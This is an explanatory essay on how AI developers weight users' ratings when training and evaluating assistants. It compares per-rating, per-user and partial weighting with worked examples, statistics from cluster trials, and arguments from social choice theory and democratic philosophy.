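# Should a user who rates more count for more? Equal voice and intensity of engagement in weighting user feedback

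## How user ratings enter training and where a weight is chosen

AI assistants such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which are programs that generate text. A company first trains a model on a vast body of writing, then adjusts it until its answers suit the people who use it. The adjustment relies partly on people's ratings of the model's answers. Companies buy many ratings from contractors and collect others from the public through buttons in the product. One member of the public may rate a thousand answers while another rates one, and a company that trains on both people's ratings has to give each person some influence. Should the first person count a thousand times as much as the second, the same, or somewhere in between? The ordinary way of training sets this weight even if nobody at the company chose it.

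### From a click to a training signal

The simplest rating is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer. A comparison requires a little more from the user, who sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. ChatGPT occasionally does this, in a feature that Cai and Li (2025) call comparison mode in *Users as Annotators*. In Meta's assistant, users can also hold a finger on a message to attach an emoji, such as a heart.

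People rarely use rating buttons. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that about 0.1% of messages on Meta's assistant received a heart. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, analysed nine weeks of logs from 372 developers using an internal coding assistant at Google, and found thumbs ratings on only about 200 of some 36,000 turns.

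The company pools whatever ratings it gets. Each row of the dataset holds a conversation, one or two answers, and a verdict. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then fit a reward model to the rows. This is a second model that gives any answer a numerical score *r* and so predicts how well people would rate it. For comparisons, the usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula of 1952, which appears in *Lecture 8* of Nathan Lambert's course on RLHF:

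$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the two answers have equal scores, the predicted split is even, and if A leads by one point, the prediction is that users will choose A 73% of the time. A thumbs rating involves only one answer, and σ(*r*) is the predicted chance of a thumbs-up. The loss for each rating is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to that rating. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the total loss as small as possible. The assistant then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

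Developers can also train an assistant on thumbs ratings without a reward model. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, points to Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, an algorithm for signals that mark a single answer as good or bad. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a less direct method, which Meta used for its chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's developers fitted one classifier to predict a thumbs-up and another to predict whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. They used both to help select the machine-written answers that the next model should imitate.

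Ratings also influence which models are released. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company gives a promising candidate to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. These data don't change the model, but they help the company decide whether to launch it. According to Lambert, some applications train on users' preferences and others use them only for evaluation. In both cases someone averages the ratings, which requires choosing how to weight them.

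Weights between people are distinct from weights between reward signals, though the two are easy to confuse. Developers usually train on several signals at once. OpenAI, which added a signal built from ChatGPT thumbs ratings in April 2025, says the relative weighting of the signals shapes the final behaviour. Han and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7, safety 0.3, and predicted hearts 0, 0.1 or 0.3. A developer can tune these weights carefully without considering how much of the heart signal comes from one person.

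### The weight inside an ordinary sum

Suppose user *u* gives *n*ᵤ ratings, and the average loss on those ratings is ℓ̄ᵤ. Then

$$\sum_{\text{all ratings}} \ell \;=\; \sum_{u} n_u\,\bar{\ell}_u$$

The left-hand side looks neutral, probably because it has no term for users. The right-hand side equals it, but multiplies each user's average loss by the number of ratings that user gave. Training on the pooled ratings is therefore equivalent to drawing users at random with probability proportional to how often they rated. A developer who simply adds up the losses is still choosing a weight for each user, namely their number of ratings.

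Other choices replace *n*ᵤ with some function *w*(*n*ᵤ). Per-rating weighting is the plain sum, *w*(*n*) = *n*. Per-user weighting, or equal voice, sets *w*(*n*) = 1, which means averaging each person's ratings first and then adding up the averages. Partial weighting is anything in between, such as *w*(*n*) = *n*ᵃ with *a* between 0 and 1, or a cap beyond which a user's extra ratings add no weight.

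Suppose one user rates 1,000 messages and approves a warm, affectionate style 90% of the time. Another 1,000 users rate one message each, and 40% of them approve the warm style. The heavy user's labelling share, the fraction of all ratings that comes from that user, is 1,000 out of 2,000, or one half.

| Rule | Weight of a user with *n* ratings | Heavy user's share of the weight | Approval of the warm style |
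|---|---|---|---|
| Per-rating | *n* | 50% | 65% |
| Partial, square root | √*n* | about 3% | 41.5% |
| Per-user | 1 | 0.1% | 40% |

In the square-root row, the heavy user has a weight of √1000, or about 31.6, and everyone else has a combined weight of 1,000. The approval rate is then (31.6 × 0.9 + 1000 × 0.4) / 1031.6.

A reward model that fits these ratings well will predict the approval rate in the last column. If every user gives a plainer style a thumbs-up half the time, training on the same data pushes the assistant toward warmth with per-rating weights and away from warmth with either of the other two rules.

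In this example, taking the square root removes nearly all of the heavy user's extra influence. The exponent *a* would have to be about 0.84 to give a result halfway between 65% and 40%, and warmth stops beating the plain style once *a* drops below roughly 0.8. Anyone who proposes partial weighting has to say which exponent they mean, because partial weighting can produce almost the whole range of outcomes.

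### When the weights make a difference

Let *p*ᵤ be the share of messages that user *u* approves, and let *N* be the number of users. Writing a bar for an average over users, and dividing the top and bottom of the per-rating average by *N*, gives

$$\frac{\sum_u n_u p_u}{\sum_u n_u} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_u p_u \;=\; \frac{\overline{np}}{\bar n} - \bar p \;=\; \frac{\overline{np} - \bar n\,\bar p}{\bar n} \;=\; \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(n,p)}{\bar n}$$

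The per-rating average minus the per-user average equals the covariance between rating count and opinion, divided by the mean count. In the example, the covariance is just under 0.5 and the mean count is just under 2, which gives the 25-point gap in the table. The same formula holds for partial weights, with *w*(*n*) in place of the rating count *n*.

So weights change the average only if people who rate a lot hold different opinions from people who rate a little. If the heavy user had approved warmth 40% of the time like everyone else, all three rules would have given 40%, and the choice of rule would have affected only how noisy the estimate was.

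The correlation alone is not enough to check for this. Covariance is correlation times the two standard deviations, so the gap also grows with how skewed the counts are. In the example, the standard deviation of the counts is about 16 times their mean. If each light user's single verdict is recorded as a 0 or a 1, the correlation between count and approval across the 1,001 users is only about 0.03. Most analysts would dismiss a correlation that small, but the gap here is 25 points.

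The identity also assumes that all users rate answers to the same prompt. In practice, users write their own prompts, and a reward model scores each answer in light of its prompt. A thousand ratings of bedtime stories will therefore mostly affect the scores of bedtime stories, though they will also change the scores of tax advice by some unknown amount.

### Using, rating and caring

A user's count *n* is the number of ratings the user has given. Treating it as a measure of how much the person uses the assistant, or of how much they care about the outcome, requires evidence.

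In the Google logs, many active developers rated nothing. Nam and colleagues sampled only people with more than ten requests. Their 372 developers averaged about 97 turns each but gave only some 200 thumbs in total, so at least 170 or so never rated anything. The pattern is similar for *Asta*, an AI research assistant for scientists. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) reports thumbs on less than 2% of the tool's reports, all from users who chose to rate. Users who clicked a link in a report were more likely to return than users who gave a thumbs-up.

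Whether someone clicks a rating button depends partly on intensity of preference, meaning how much they care about getting one answer rather than another, but also on other things. Explicit feedback takes effort and few people give it. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of recommendation feeds, reports that this skews the data toward more expressive users. It also notes that people are more willing to give feedback on media and entertainment than on complex tasks. Hearts on Meta's assistant fit that pattern. Han and colleagues found them clustered in emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, often as a friendly way to end a chat. Someone using an assistant to draft an asylum appeal may care enormously about the answer and never rate it.

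In some pipelines, people supply ratings just by using the product, because a lack of response also counts as a rating. Han and colleagues labelled a message 1 if it received a heart and 0 if it did not, so a person who sends ten thousand messages and never attaches a heart can supply ten thousand zeros. Nie and colleagues fitted a classifier to predict whether a conversation continues, and there too every answer gets a label, based on whether it received a reply within ten minutes. With signals like these, per-rating weighting weights people by engagement, meaning how much they use the product.

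### What developers have published

The most explicit published rules are about prompts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, was trained with at most 200 prompts per user ID. This limited how much of the training material one customer could supply, but about 40 contractors, not the customers, judged the answers. In the worked example, capping each user at 200 ratings would cut the heavy user's share of the weight from half to a sixth, and approval of warmth from 65% to 48%.

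Ouyang and colleagues also faced a version of the weighting problem within each prompt. A contractor ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. These comparisons contain much of the same information, and the reward model overfitted when the developers shuffled them all into one dataset. They instead kept each prompt's comparisons together and divided the loss by their number, so a ranking of nine answers has the same weight as a ranking of four. This is per-user weighting applied to prompts instead of users, though the developers did it for statistical reasons rather than fairness.

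Meta's publications describe several kinds of weights. Nie and colleagues allowed no single chat character to supply more than 3% of the conversations they sampled. They also balanced short conversations against long ones, with the stated aim of serving both newcomers and "power user retention". They list no cap per user. Han and colleagues raised the share of messages with hearts from about 0.1% of all messages to 10% of the training set, which multiplies the weight of a heart relative to a non-heart by roughly a hundred. Their description of that dataset mentions no limit on how many examples one person may contribute.

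The live tests at Meta are more informative because the formulas are public. Nie and colleagues judge a new model on two measures. For "breadth", they record whether each user was active in each period of a one-week test, average within the user, and then average across users, which gives every user an equal voice. "Depth" is the total engagement of active users divided by the number of active users. If engagement is counted in messages, one person who goes from 1,000 messages to 2,000 raises depth as much as 1,000 people who each send one more. The two measures can differ widely, as when one version of the model gained 4.5% in breadth and 18.2% in depth. The gain in depth could come from a modest increase among most users or a large one among a few, and the published averages are not enough to tell which.

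Han and colleagues used a per-message average for their own test. They assigned users at random to different models, then divided hearts by messages over a million prompts per model, treating every prompt as independent. One user's prompts are surely not independent, so the true uncertainty is larger than the published figure. For the milder of their two heart-trained models, which raised the heart rate by 9.7%, the interval only just excludes zero, and an increase in variance of about 17% would make it include zero. The interval for the stronger model's 28% gain would still exclude zero after a much larger increase.

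Outside the companies, Cai and Li propose weighting users by how carefully they rate. They would show each user answers from two models, one known to be stronger, and estimate how far the user's choices differ from random ones. Only labels from attentive users would go into training. The number of ratings a user gives isn't part of the criterion, but it matters in practice because a single choice is hardly enough to tell a careful reader from a careless one. Their main analysis also assumes that the stronger model wins equally often with every attentive user. If that assumption is wrong, the method can't distinguish unusual taste from inattention.

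The rest of the public record contains little about how much each user counts. OpenAI describes its launch tests as relying on "aggregate metrics" and gives no weight per user. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) reports that the new model won 64.78% of blind comparisons on live traffic during a two-week rollout, but does not state how many choices each user made. As the worked example shows, a pooled figure of 65% is compatible with 40% approval per person, but only with a very lopsided set of raters. Lambert ranks preference data collection among the most opaque parts of RLHF and adds that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

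## The case for counting every rating

Per-rating weighting is the default, but there are good reasons to choose it deliberately. Heavy users experience the most of the assistant's behaviour. Companies often judge a model by its average message, so it seems right to train it on the same average. Giving some people's ratings less weight also wastes data that were hard to collect.

### Power in proportion to stakes

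Suppose an update makes an assistant curt. Someone who opens it forty times a day will put up with this every time, while someone who opens it once a year may never notice. It seems odd to give them the same say in how the assistant talks.

In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) argue that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stakes in it, which would explain the oddness. A person's stake is how much the choice between the available options would affect how well their life goes. Feeling strongly about the matter is not enough to give someone a stake. On this view, "one person, one vote" is a special case that suits national elections, where citizens' stakes are roughly equal. The same principle explains why towns run their own affairs and shareholders vote by the number of shares they hold, since stakes there are unequal.

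Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue for proportional power partly from equal respect. The usual argument from equal respect to equal votes assumes that everyone has equal stakes. When stakes differ a lot, equal votes let people who are hardly affected outvote the people most affected. Brighouse and Fleurbaey also argue from autonomy. Nearly everyone agrees that a person should decide alone about matters that concern only that person, and proportional power extends this to matters that concern some people more than others.

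Their remaining argument is a short theorem. Let *I*ᵢ(*x*) measure how well person *i* fares under option *x*. In a vote between *x* and *y*, give each person the weight |*I*ᵢ(*x*) − *I*ᵢ(*y*)|, and suppose that everyone votes for the option that is better for them. The votes for *x* then add up to the total gain of those who do better under *x*, and the votes for *y* add up to the total loss of everyone else. So *x* wins exactly when

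$$\sum_i I_i(x) > \sum_i I_i(y)$$

The weighted majority always picks the option with the greater total. (Brighouse and Fleurbaey first pass each *I*ᵢ through a concave function, which gives priority to people who are badly off.) The vote is still necessary because the weights record the size of each person's stake but not which side the person is on.

To apply this to an assistant, suppose a user will send *m* messages, and each will go better by *d* under one version of the model than under another. The user's stake in the choice of version is *m*|*d*|. If |*d*| is about the same for everyone, stakes are proportional to messages, and if everyone also rates the same fraction of their messages, stakes are proportional to ratings. Per-rating weighting then gives each user the weight the theorem requires.

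### Total use and the stake in one choice

The weak point is *d*, because total use reflects a person's stake in the assistant as a whole, while the theorem requires their stake in the particular choice. A programmer may send a thousand messages a month and not care whether the assistant uses emoji, while somebody else's only message of the year is about a chest pain. Brighouse and Fleurbaey themselves insist that stakes be specific to the choice. If someone cares greatly about A against B and hardly at all about B against C, a single "medium" stake would misrepresent them on both questions.

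Counting every rating is less vulnerable to this objection than it may seem, partly because each rating belongs to a prompt, so a user's weight already varies by subject. Angell and Huseby (2020) argue in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* that a person's weight on a decision should depend only on how much it affects them, regardless of their votes on other decisions. They imagine three people voting on three proposals, each of which matters enormously to a different person, who favours it, and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. All three proposals fail if votes are equal and pass if votes are proportional to stakes. If a programmer, a novelist and a landlord each mostly rate answers in their own line of work, per-rating weighting similarly gives each of them the most say where they have the most at stake.

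Per-user weighting can do worse than counting every rating when people rate different subjects. It resembles a proposal by Goodin and Tanasoca, which Angell and Huseby reject, to give everyone the same total voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them. Suppose two people each rate 20 answers about tax, and one of them also rates 980 bedtime stories. If a developer averages each person's ratings before pooling them, the second person's tax ratings get a fiftieth of the weight of the first person's, even though rating bedtime stories is no reason to count them for less. The developer could fix this by averaging each person's ratings within a subject, so this is an objection to the simplest form of equal voice, not to every form.

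Indifference also tends to cancel out. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a user who prefers A by *d* points picks A with probability σ(*d*). Over *n* comparisons, the user therefore moves the pooled count away from an even split by

$$n\left(\sigma(d)-\tfrac{1}{2}\right) \approx \frac{n\,d}{4} \quad \text{for small } d$$

A heavy user with no preference has *d* = 0 and adds nothing to either side, however many comparisons they make. A user with a mild preference contributes roughly in proportion to *n* times *d*, which is proportional to their stake if the number of ratings rises in proportion to the number of messages. So a plain count of comparisons contains some information about *d*.

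The approximation breaks down for strong preferences. A user with a one-point preference for A picks it 23 percentage points more often than an even split. A user with a ten-point preference picks A almost every time, or about 50 percentage points above an even split, so a preference ten times as strong has only about twice the effect. The formula also treats careless users as indifferent, since both make choices that look random. Counting comparisons is thus a reasonable proxy for stakes in small matters of style, but a bad one for the rare user to whom the choice matters enormously. It also depends on people rating in proportion to their use, which the Google logs give reason to doubt.

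Optional rating may also support equal voice. Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that a 40% minority with a lot at stake can win an equal vote if enough of an indifferent majority don't vote. Similarly, if people who don't care never rate, giving each rater equal weight already favors people with something at stake.

### Training on the average message

Medical statisticians face a similar choice between averages. Cluster-randomised trials assign whole groups of people, such as hospitals or villages, to treatments. In *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials*, Kahan, Li and colleagues (2022) imagine a trial with six hospitals. The treatment improves the outcome by 5 points in three hospitals of 10 patients each, and by 1 point in three hospitals of 100 patients each. The average benefit is about 1.4 points (450/330) across patients but 3 points across hospitals.

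Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. Kahan and colleagues recommend the average per patient if the aim is to reduce deaths, because it gives the effect on the population. If a trial is meant to change how doctors prescribe antibiotics, the average per doctor may also be of interest.

Here users take the place of hospitals and messages the place of patients, so a company that wants as many messages as possible to go well should care about the average message. Han and colleagues judged their models this way, by hearts per message. It would be strange to train for the average user but judge the result by the average message. The same reasoning supports equal voice, though, if the company judges models by the average user, as Nie and colleagues do with "breadth". The argument from fit shows that training and evaluation should use the same average, but not which one. The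 *CRT-Estimands Framework*, a set of consensus guidelines for these trials, mentions another option, which is to give equal weight to each month within each cluster. For an assistant, a user active for a year would then count twelve times as much as one active for a month, however many messages either sends.

Even a company that cares only about the average message shouldn't simply count ratings, because most messages have no rating. Suppose one user sends 10,000 messages and rates 10 of them, while another sends 100 and rates 50. The first user sends 99% of the messages but gets only 17% of the weight if every rating counts equally. To represent the average message, the company would have to weight each rating by the number of messages that user sent divided by the number they rated. These weights can be very large, which makes the average noisy, and they can't account for users who never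 rate.

### What a thousand ratings are worth

The information argument is the easiest to test with numbers. Statisticians measure the precision of a weighted average by its effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted, independent ratings that would give the same precision. If rating *j* has weight *w*ⱼ and all the ratings are independent, this is (Σ*w*ⱼ)² / Σ*w*ⱼ². Per-user weighting gives each of a user's *n*ᵤ ratings the weight 1/*n*ᵤ, so with *N* users the effective sample size becomes

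$$\frac{N^2}{\sum_u 1/n_u}$$

Suppose 500 users give 100 ratings each and another 500 give one rating each, for a total of 50,500. If each user has equal weight, the average is only as precise as one taken from about 1,980 equally weighted ratings. Equal voice loses 96% of the information in this example, which looks like a strong argument against it.

The calculation assumes that two ratings by the same person are as independent as ratings by two strangers, but someone who likes warm answers today will probably like them tomorrow. Guittet, Ravaud and Giraudeau (2006), in *Planning a cluster randomized trial with unequal cluster sizes*, define the relevant correlation as the share of total variance that lies between clusters. Here each user is a cluster of ratings, so *r* is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from lasting differences between people.

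Let *s*² be the variance of a single rating. When one person gives *n* ratings, averaging them shrinks the part of the variance that changes from rating to rating, but does nothing to the part that belongs to the person. The variance of the average is therefore

$$r s^2 + \frac{(1-r)s^2}{n} = s^2\,\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}$$

A single rating from each of *k* different people would give an average with variance *s*²/*k*. Setting the two equal shows that *n* ratings by one person reveal as much about the population as single ratings from

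$$k = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

people. At *r* = 0.1, ten ratings are worth about 5 single raters, a hundred are worth 9, and a thousand are worth 10. No number of ratings can be worth more than 1/*r*. A thousand ratings would be worth about 91 people at *r* = 0.01 and only two at *r* = 0.5.

The value 0.1 is illustrative. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports most correlations of this kind as between 0.00 and 0.20, but those figures come from trials on groups such as seminar classes. One person's repeated ratings on the same matter of taste may well be more alike than the results of two students in the same seminar.

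The most precise weights are inversely proportional to the variance of each user's average, so they are proportional to *n*/(1+(*n*−1)*r*). They rise with the number of ratings and then level off. The table compares them with the two simple rules for the group of 1,000 users above and for the earlier example, in which one user gave 1,000 ratings and 1,000 users gave one each.

| Weight of a user with *n* ratings | One very heavy user, *r* = 0 | One very heavy user, *r* = 0.1 | 500 heavy users, *r* = 0 | 500 heavy users, *r* = 0.1 |
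|---|---|---|---|---|
| *n* (per-rating) | 2,000 | 39 | 50,500 | 4,675 |
| 1 (per-user) | 1,002 | 1,002 | 1,980 | 1,803 |
| *n*/(1+(*n*−1)*r*) | 2,000 | 1,010 | 50,500 | 5,087 |

Counting every rating works well when hundreds of heavy users supply the ratings. It works very badly when one person dominates, because half of the average then depends on that person's taste, and 2,000 ratings are only as precise as 39 independent ones. The information argument therefore supports a weight that levels off as a user's ratings accumulate, at a height that depends on *r*, rather than per-rating weighting in general.

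Skewed counts also make product tests less reliable than they look. Guittet and colleagues simulated trials in which 20% of the clusters contained 80% of the people. In one design with ten clusters per arm and a correlation of only 0.02, the standard formula they used put the chance of detecting a real effect at 80%. The actual chance was 62%, and the false positive rate was 9% instead of 5%. Anyone who plans a live test of an assistant based on the average number of messages per user risks the same mistake.

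A better defence of heavy users' data is that a reward model has to learn about answers as well as about people. If one user marks down a thousand different factual errors, most other users would have marked them down too, so each rating is nearly as informative as one from a new person. Lasting differences between people contribute little to the variance of such ratings, so *r* is close to zero. For matters of taste, such as warmth or length, *r* is probably much higher. A developer who wants to preserve information therefore has reason to let weights level off early for matters of taste and late, or never, for matters of fact.

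All of this assumes that the number of ratings is unrelated to opinion. If the two are related, the levelling-off weights estimate neither the average message nor the average user. Kahan and colleagues show that common methods with weights of this kind are biased in this situation, however large the sample. In the example with 500 heavy users, suppose heavy users approve of warmth 90% of the time and light users 40%. The per-user average is 65% and the per-rating average is 89.5%. The most precise weights at *r* = 0.1 give 85%. They reduce the standard error from roughly 1.1 percentage points with per-user weights to 0.7, but they move the estimate by 20 points. A company with millions of ratings has little noise to remove, so these weights would be a poor choice if it wanted the average user's opinion.

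The arguments from information and from stakes therefore can't simply be added together. The information argument requires heavy and light users to agree on average, and in that case the weights don't affect the average. If the two groups disagree on average, the argument from stakes matters, but extra precision is no longer a neutral reason to prefer heavy users' ratings.

### Pooled training as a lottery among raters

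*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves what pooled training does when people disagree. It describes each answer by numerical features, such as warmth and length, and assumes that a person's utility from an answer is a weighted sum of those features, with weights θᵢ that differ from person to person. A query *z* is a choice between two answers, and α_z is the difference between their features, so person *i* prefers the first answer by α_z·θᵢ units of utility.

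Training fits a single set of weights θ̂ to everyone's comparisons. Let μ_z be the fraction of labels on query *z* that favour the first answer. At the minimum of the loss the slope is zero, which means that

$$\mathbb{E}_z\!\left[\left(\mu_z - \sigma(\alpha_z\cdot\hat\theta)\right)\alpha_z\right] = 0$$

Suppose the finished model picks the first answer with probability σ(α_z·θ̂). A person's expected welfare, compared with tossing a coin on every query, is the average of (α_z·θᵢ)(σ(α_z·θ̂) − ½). By the equation above, this average stays the same for every person if we replace the model's probability with μ_z, which is the chance of getting the first answer by following a label drawn at random from those on the query. Pooled training therefore has the same effect on each person's expected welfare as letting a randomly drawn rater settle each query, with heavier raters more likely to be drawn.

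If raters also make no errors, and each person's labelling share is the same on every query, the effect on welfare is the same as choosing one person by lottery and letting that person decide everything. Economists call this a random dictatorship. A person's chance of winning the lottery equals their labelling share, so someone who supplied half of the ratings has a one-in-two chance, compared with one in 1,001 if each of 1,001 users counts equally.

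The proof assumes that the queries in training match those in use and that the model answers with the fitted probabilities. A product that always returned the higher-scoring answer could give complete control to a group that supplied 51% of the labels. The assumption of linear utilities seems less of a problem. When Wojtowicz and colleagues allowed for curved utilities in four datasets, deploying a model as if utilities were linear reduced welfare by at most 4%.

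Random dictatorship is strategyproof, meaning that nobody can do better by misreporting their preferences. A dishonest vote can only make the answer that the voter likes less more likely to win. Gibbard proved in 1977 that if people may have any preferences, no other rule is both strategyproof and certain to follow a unanimous preference. But the guarantee applies to raters only if the developer fixes everyone's weight before the reports come in. With an open rating button, users can raise their own weight by clicking more often, so per-rating weighting rewards extra clicking even though it removes the incentive to misreport. The guarantee also holds for any fixed weights, including equal ones, so it gives no reason to prefer weighting by labelling shares.

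It also fails when honest choices are noisy. A user who mildly prefers warm answers would, if honest, sometimes pick the plain one. By always picking the warm one, the user pulls the model further toward warmth, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such exaggeration always benefits the user. The gap between noisy training and the strategyproof lottery shrinks as raters become more decisive.

A lottery also ignores how much people care, which is a more serious problem. Suppose 99 users prefer plain answers by one point each, and one user prefers warm answers by 100 points. Warm answers give the greater total, by 100 to 99. With equal shares and noiseless ratings, the lottery gives warm answers only 1% of the time, so it picks the better option less often than a coin toss would. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that for any fixed weights, there are preferences under which the lottery achieves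 an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare.

In this example, the lottery does little better than a coin toss even when weights are proportional to stakes. The user with the strong preference would then have 100/199 of the weight. That is enough to win Brighouse and Fleurbaey's weighted majority vote, so everyone gets warm answers. The lottery gives warm answers 50.3% of the time and achieves about half a percent of the possible welfare gain over a coin toss. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem is about majority votes, so a developer who trains on pooled ratings can't rely on it, even if the number of ratings measures stakes perfectly.

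Real preferences are less extreme than this. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated how much welfare an equal-chance lottery loses, compared with the best possible model, in four sets of human choices. The loss was 15.7% for choices about who should receive a kidney, 26.0% for comparisons of language-model answers by 2,387 people, 31.0% for the distribution of donated food, and 41.8% for trolley problems. It was smaller where majorities were larger. These losses are well below the worst case, but a quarter of the attainable welfare is still a lot to lose on chatbot answers. These figures are also for equal weights. Weighting the lottery by each person's share of the labels could make the losses larger or smaller, depending on whether the people who label most have tastes closer to or further from the average.

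## The case for one user, one voice

A developer who trains a model on pooled ratings has to decide how much weight each rater gets. Equal weight is the obvious choice, but a heavy user can fairly ask what justifies it. The best-known justification comes from voting theory, although it assumes part of what it is supposed to prove.

### Majority rule and anonymity

Suppose a group chooses between two options, and each person votes for one of them or declares indifference. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that majority rule is the only method that meets four conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives them in modern form:

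- **Universal domain:** the method works for every possible combination of votes.
- **Anonymity:** if the same votes come from different people, the result stays the same.
- **Neutrality:** if everyone reverses their vote, the result reverses.
- **Positive responsiveness:** if some voters move toward an option and nobody else changes, the result doesn't move away from that option, and a tie breaks in its favour.

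The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the number of votes on each side matters. If the two sides are equal, reversing every vote leaves the numbers unchanged, but neutrality requires the result to reverse too, so it must be a tie. If one voter then moves toward an option, positive responsiveness makes that option win, and it keeps winning as more voters join. Hansen (2009), in slides that share the title of May's paper, gives an example of a method that counts one person's vote twice and meets every condition except anonymity.

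Whether per-rating weighting violates anonymity depends on what counts as a ballot. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) defines anonymity as the requirement that the result stay the same if two voters exchange ballots before submitting them. If a heavy user exchanges 1,000 ratings for a light user's single one, the pooled total doesn't change, so per-rating weighting passes the test, as does any rule whose weights depend only on the number of ratings. It fails only if the two users exchange opinions but keep their rating counts. The issue doesn't arise in May's theorem because each ballot there contains only a direction. The theorem therefore supports equal voice only if repeating an opinion shouldn't make it stronger, which is the point in dispute.

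The theorem also covers only two options, while an assistant can choose among countless answers. Hansen notes Arrow's objection that with more than two options, many methods meet the conditions, including plurality voting and adding up ranks. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether anonymity should apply to AI feedback, since a developer might have good reason to give more weight to experienced raters or less to raters who copy each other.

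### Equal citizens and equal customers

Democratic theorists try to justify the equality that May's theorem takes for granted. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), Robert Dahl made voting equality one of the criteria for a democratic process, meaning that at the decisive stage every citizen should have an equal opportunity to express a choice and each choice should count equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* similarly defines democracy as group decision-making with some kind of equality among the participants at an essential stage. Families and firms can be democratic in this sense, but the definition leaves open whether they should be.

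One argument for giving users an equal voice starts from liberty. People's lives depend on a social, legal and cultural environment that no one can control alone, so each person gets a share of control only with an equal voice and vote. An assistant's default manner is a small part of such an environment, because it reaches everyone who uses the product. The encyclopedia's entry raises the serious difficulty that people who lose a vote don't control the result either, so the argument seems to require unanimity. The argument is also weaker for a product than for a state, since it's easier to change assistants than countries.

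The instrumental argument applies better to user feedback. John Stuart Mill argued that when everyone has some power, decision-makers have to take more people's interests into account. In the earlier example, one user gave 1,000 ratings and 1,000 users gave one each. If every rating counts equally, a developer gains as much approval by winning over that one user as by winning over all the others. The developer has to please many people if each user has equal weight instead.

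Equal weighting is still a value judgement, as Hayden (2003) argues in *The False Promise of One Person, One Vote*, which examines the American cases on electoral districts of unequal size. Vermont's largest district once had 987 times as many people as its smallest, and each elected one representative. Hayden doesn't defend such districts, but argues that we count people equally because we have no value-free way to compare the strength of their preferences. If that is the reason for giving users an equal voice, it would no longer apply once a company could reliably measure how much each user cares.

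### Equal interests and equal scales

Utilitarians have their own maxim of equality, "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one", which Mill attributed to Jeremy Bentham. Guidi, in *Everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one*, treats it as a principle of equal consideration of interests. A given amount of happiness counts the same whoever has it. But a person with more at stake adds more to the total, so the maxim fits giving people power in proportion to their stakes better than it fits giving them equal votes.

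In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill wrote that everyone ought to have a voice, but that an equal voice "is a totally different proposition". Turner (2024) writes in *What justifies electoral voice?* that Mill wanted more competent people to have more votes, yet thought it a "personal injustice" to deny anyone a say. Partial weighting would satisfy both demands if the extra weight went to competent raters. Mill's argument doesn't support giving extra weight to people merely because they rate often.

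Relative utilitarianism is closer to equal voice. John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that, given certain axioms of rationality and respect for unanimous preferences, social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. As *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) points out, Harsanyi did not identify the weights. Relative utilitarians choose them by putting everyone on the same scale, with 0 for a person's worst option and 1 for the best:

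$$\tilde u_i(x)=\frac{u_i(x)-\min u_i}{\max u_i-\min u_i}$$

Relative utilitarianism rescales each person's utilities and then adds them up. Dhillon and Mertens (1999) derived this rule in *Relative Utilitarianism* from weakened versions of the conditions in Arrow's impossibility theorem, chiefly by allowing strength of preference to matter.

In *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, Karni and Weymark (2024) derived relative utilitarianism by adding one condition to Harsanyi's. The condition is that society should be indifferent between two options if two people have opposite, equally strong preferences and nobody else cares. They measure strength with gambles. If someone finds a version of an assistant as good as a gamble with a 70% chance of their favourite version and a 30% chance of their least favourite, that version scores 0.7. The strength of their preference between two versions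 is the difference between the versions' scores.

If the issues are independent of one another, the common scale works like a budget. The gap between a person's best and worst combination is 1, so the amounts they put on the separate issues must add up to 1. Here is how three users might spend their budgets on an assistant's warmth and the length of its answers:

| User | Warmth | Length |
|---|---|---|
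| A | 0.9 for warm | 0.1 for long |
| B | 0.2 for plain | 0.8 for short |
| C | 0.3 for plain | 0.7 for short |

A majority vote on each issue gives plain, short answers, and A gets nothing. Relative utilitarianism gives warm, short answers, because warmth wins by 0.9 to 0.5 and brevity by 1.5 to 0.1, for a total utility of 2.4 instead of 2.0. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) compares such a budget to having one vote and an equal say, and warns that without a common scale the result favours whoever's utilities are scaled up the most.

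The rule has drawbacks. It treats people as equally capable of well-being even if they aren't, which Karni and Weymark acknowledge is an ethical assumption. It also gives someone who barely cares how an assistant behaves the same budget as someone who relies on it every day.

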